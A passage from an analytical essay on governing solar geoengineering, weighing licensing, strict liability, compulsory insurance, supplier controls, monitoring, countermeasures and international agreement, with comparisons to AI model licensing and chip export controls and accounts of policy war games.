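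People who oppose deployment have a reason to object even to a harmless first test, because its success would make a larger one easier to justify. Sikina Jinnah, who led an analysis of SCoPEx in *Science*, concluded that researchers must consult the public even if they expect no physical effect, because the subject matters deeply to many people.

Critics and supporters of outdoor tests disagree about how much knowledge was lost. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) call it "fundamentally naive" to expect small tests to reveal the effects of deployment, because natural weather variations would hide them. Supporters hope the tests will show whether a technique is useful and ease critics' concerns, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). The critics are right about rainfall, which a kilogram of dust can't measurably change. But a kilogram is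 enough to study how particles clump together and react with the surrounding air, which Stardust's room-temperature tests didn't answer.

Make Sunsets, which had no advisory committee to satisfy or university reputation to protect, kept launching in the meantime. Marcus reports that the company says it has delivered 207,007 cooling credits. At one gram of sulphur dioxide per credit, that is about 207 kilograms, roughly a hundred times the mass SCoPEx would have released.

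This contrast shows that informal pressure restrains some actors far more than others, and that the amount of material released has little to do with which actors are restrained. It doesn't prove that stopping public research drives work into private hands, since Stardust's founders started their company in 2023, a year before Harvard gave up.

### Licensing, and the cost of saying no

A licensing system lets a government approve good projects and refuse bad ones. The International Law Commission has recommended such systems for risky activities, and space law requires them. Licensing suits technologies such as ships, satellites and aircraft fleets, which have a few identifiable operators.

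A regulator might require only public notice for a small release but a full assessment and a permit for a larger one. POST classes outdoor experiments that release between one kilogram and one ton as small-scale, and those that release up to 1,000 tonnes as intermediate. Everything Make Sunsets says it has released would still count as small-scale.

Companies can look for a more lenient regulator, as Swarm did by launching from India. A home state can make this harder by licensing its citizens and companies wherever they act, as Canada does for ocean fertilisation. The owners could then form a new company abroad, so the rule works best if the main countries with the necessary technology adopt similar rules.

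Licensing also has a cost when regulators refuse beneficial projects. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 projects, of which 95 would each do $1 million of good and five would each do $50 million of harm. If it blocks four of the harmful projects and 30 of the good ones, it prevents $200 million of harm and loses $30 million of benefits. If each harmful project would do only $5 million of harm, the same decisions would prevent $20 million of harm, less than the $30 million of benefits lost. Licensing is therefore much easier to justify for a fleet of tankers, which could do more harm, than for a few balloons.

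In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, but no current AI law requires a general licence.

Critics of licensing fear that it would protect the largest companies from competition. If tests, lawyers and delay cost $5 million per application, they would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting small models would spare smaller developers, but small models catch up with larger ones so quickly that exempt models would soon have abilities that previously required a licence.

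An AI licence could also deny people abroad a useful model, as British banks found while they waited for Claude Mythos Preview. If an American developer had to wait six months for its licence, a Chinese company might publish a comparable model in the meantime.

### Why liability deters so little

Strict liability, which the International Law Commission's 2006 principles recommend, makes a deployer pay for the harm it causes, even if it took care to avoid it. It suits activities whose damage can be traced to one operator with enough money to pay for it.

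Liability for damage deters a poor company much less than a rich one. Suppose a firm with $500,000 expects to earn $200,000 from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. On average the release does $10 million of harm, so the firm should not go ahead. But the firm can't lose more than its $500,000, and a 1% chance of losing that costs it only $5,000 on average, so it would still expect to gain $195,000.

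If p is the chance of an accident, D the damage and A the deployer's assets, the deployer expects to pay p × A whenever D is larger than A. Raising the damages from $1 billion to $10 billion would not change this firm's expected payment. Even a company with Stardust's $75 million would expect to pay only $750,000, less than a tenth of the average harm. Victims would also have to prove what caused their losses. If they could prove it in one case out of five, the small firm's expected payment would fall to $1,000.

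Compulsory insurance, which the same principles recommend, would change the firm's decision. If the law required the small firm to carry $100 million of cover, the insurer would have to charge at least $1 million to break even. That is five times the expected profit, so the firm would not launch. It could avoid the rule by moving to a country that did not require insurance, unless the countries where it sells its product also required it.

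Insurers would struggle to estimate the risk of something nobody has tried. They might refuse to cover any release, even a harmless one, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban imposed by private companies. The problem is worse for open AI models, because the developer would need cover for what millions of strangers might do. A large company could perhaps buy that cover, but a university probably couldn't, and the criminals who did the damage would be uninsured.

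### Suppliers, hosts and buyers

A government can restrain a deployer indirectly by influencing a supplier the deployer depends on. For large-scale stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the obvious suppliers are the makers of jet engines. For AI, they are the makers of the specialised chips used to train and run large models, and the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. This approach doesn't work when the materials are easy to get, as with sulphur and balloons for small-scale SAI, or a dead rabbit and a blender for farmers spreading a rabbit virus.

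Hosts can stop smaller projects, as SCoPEx and Alameda showed, but a mobile deployer may find another host. When Spain turned away the Planktos ship, it went to Madeira. An insurer can have a similar effect by refusing cover if ports or airports admit only insured vessels and aircraft.

Reducing demand for cooling credits may be the best way to restrain a company like Make Sunsets, which depends on selling them. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers have recommended against cooling credits linked to solar geoengineering, according to Marcus. If regulators didn't recognize the credits, firms couldn't use them to meet climate targets, wherever the balloons were launched. This wouldn't stop customers who want to support the company, or a billionaire paying for deployment without selling credits.

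Control through suppliers also concentrates power in the countries where the suppliers are based. The American and British governments could refuse engines to a reckless billionaire, but also to a group of hot countries that had a careful plan and their neighbours' consent.

### Monitoring and countermeasures

Monitoring needs less agreement than the other measures, and nobody can avoid satellites by moving to another country. It suits large stratospheric programmes best because they would be hard to hide. Outsiders depend on AI developers to disclose what goes wrong during testing, as Australia depended on disclosure after the Medicare intrusion. Requiring developers to promptly warn affected foreign governments would have helped, with little burden on anyone else.

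Once another state has detected a large SAI programme, it might try to undo the cooling. It could do this by adding something that warms the planet or by physically disrupting the reflective particles, according to *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, 2018). Parker argues that a state that could credibly threaten either would in effect have a veto over solar geoengineering.

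A more recent study suggests a weaker kind of control. University of Exeter's *‘Atmospheric Scrubbing’ could reduce cooling effects of stratospheric aerosol injections, study shows* describes simulations in which calcite particles made the cooling particles grow larger and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. This removed 30% to 40% of the aerosol and about a third of the cooling. If cooling rises in proportion to the sulphur, the deployer could restore it by sending up 50% more. In the fifteenth year of Smith and Wagner's programme, this would raise the cost from $4.1 billion to about $6.2 billion. The United States could easily pay the difference, though it might stop a billionaire.

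A state that scattered calcite to counteract another release would also be deploying a technology without other countries' consent. Those countries would face the side effects of both releases and might not know which one had caused a drought. If the original deployer is a private company, its home state can more safely ground the aircraft. Defensive measures such as vaccinating rabbits or repairing software protect the defender without affecting third countries.

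### Would states agree?

A ban or a common licensing system would require governments to limit themselves, and Weitzman's voting rule would also require them to accept being outvoted. Governments once came close to banning solar geoengineering. Möller and Young recount that in 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on changing the environment that would in effect have prohibited it. The United States insisted on weaker wording, and the resulting convention, which restricts hostile uses, is not generally seen as a legal obstacle to solar geoengineering. More recently, Switzerland tried and failed to get the United Nations to regulate geoengineering, according to Green.

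Rivalry between the great powers makes agreement harder. Lazard finds that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, and Kelkar (2026) writes in *Weather sovereignty* that the US and Chinese governments are beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a national security matter. A government that thinks this way may fear keeping an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it.

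That fear dominated a war game at Queen Mary University of London, which *Wired* reported in October 2026. Several dozen scientists, soldiers, former officials and international relations experts played governments, companies, campaigners and indigenous groups. In the scenario, an emergency United Nations committee met in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028. The American and Chinese players refused to sign anything that would limit research in their "national interest" or let the other side get ahead. TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male* describes the game in detail.

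Then the Russian team received a fictional intelligence report about an aircraft near the Bering Strait that was supposedly part of an American programme. The Americans called the report disinformation and began to suspect China, whose players had offered a technology exchange to the person playing SpaceX. That player told the Americans about the offer. Accusations multiplied and delegations walked out, although China was not running any experiment in the scenario. News of climate disasters hardly changed anyone's position, according to Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), and the last round also ended without an agreement.

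The organisers say that the game was not a prediction, and its design supports this. They gave the players misleading information to see how they would react, and no player faced real consequences for walking out. Danielle Young, the game's organiser, had also argued in her essay with Möller that researchers should take rivalry between states as their starting point. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference abstract about a series of such workshops, explains that they were meant to explore possible points of failure instead of steering players towards an ideal solution. Such a game can show how talks might collapse, but not how likely a collapse is.

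The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has written four scenarios set in 2036. Its *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents them as a way for policymakers to test whether their rules would hold up under different political and commercial conditions. Lavery and Scharf (2025), in *Strategic foresight on climate-changed futures*, describe the method as people jointly imagining possible paths to a decision. The scenarios are not predictions. They also do not independently confirm Young's view, since the same publicly funded British project supported both her essay and the scenarios.

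In 2019, about sixty people from sixteen countries spent three days in Banff, Canada, on an earlier exercise that dealt directly with unauthorised deployment. Its organisers write in Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* that such exercises prove nothing, but can suggest which responses look more promising or more dangerous.

ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) draws a cautiously hopeful lesson from two studies led by the Centre for Future Generations. National interests tended to outweigh climate concerns in the negotiations, and the players often overlooked the scientists. But the studies also suggested that countries might begin to cooperate on independent evidence and better monitoring. Neither the United States nor China would have to give up research to do so. In the London game, monitoring that both sides trusted could have shown the Americans that China had no experiment under way.
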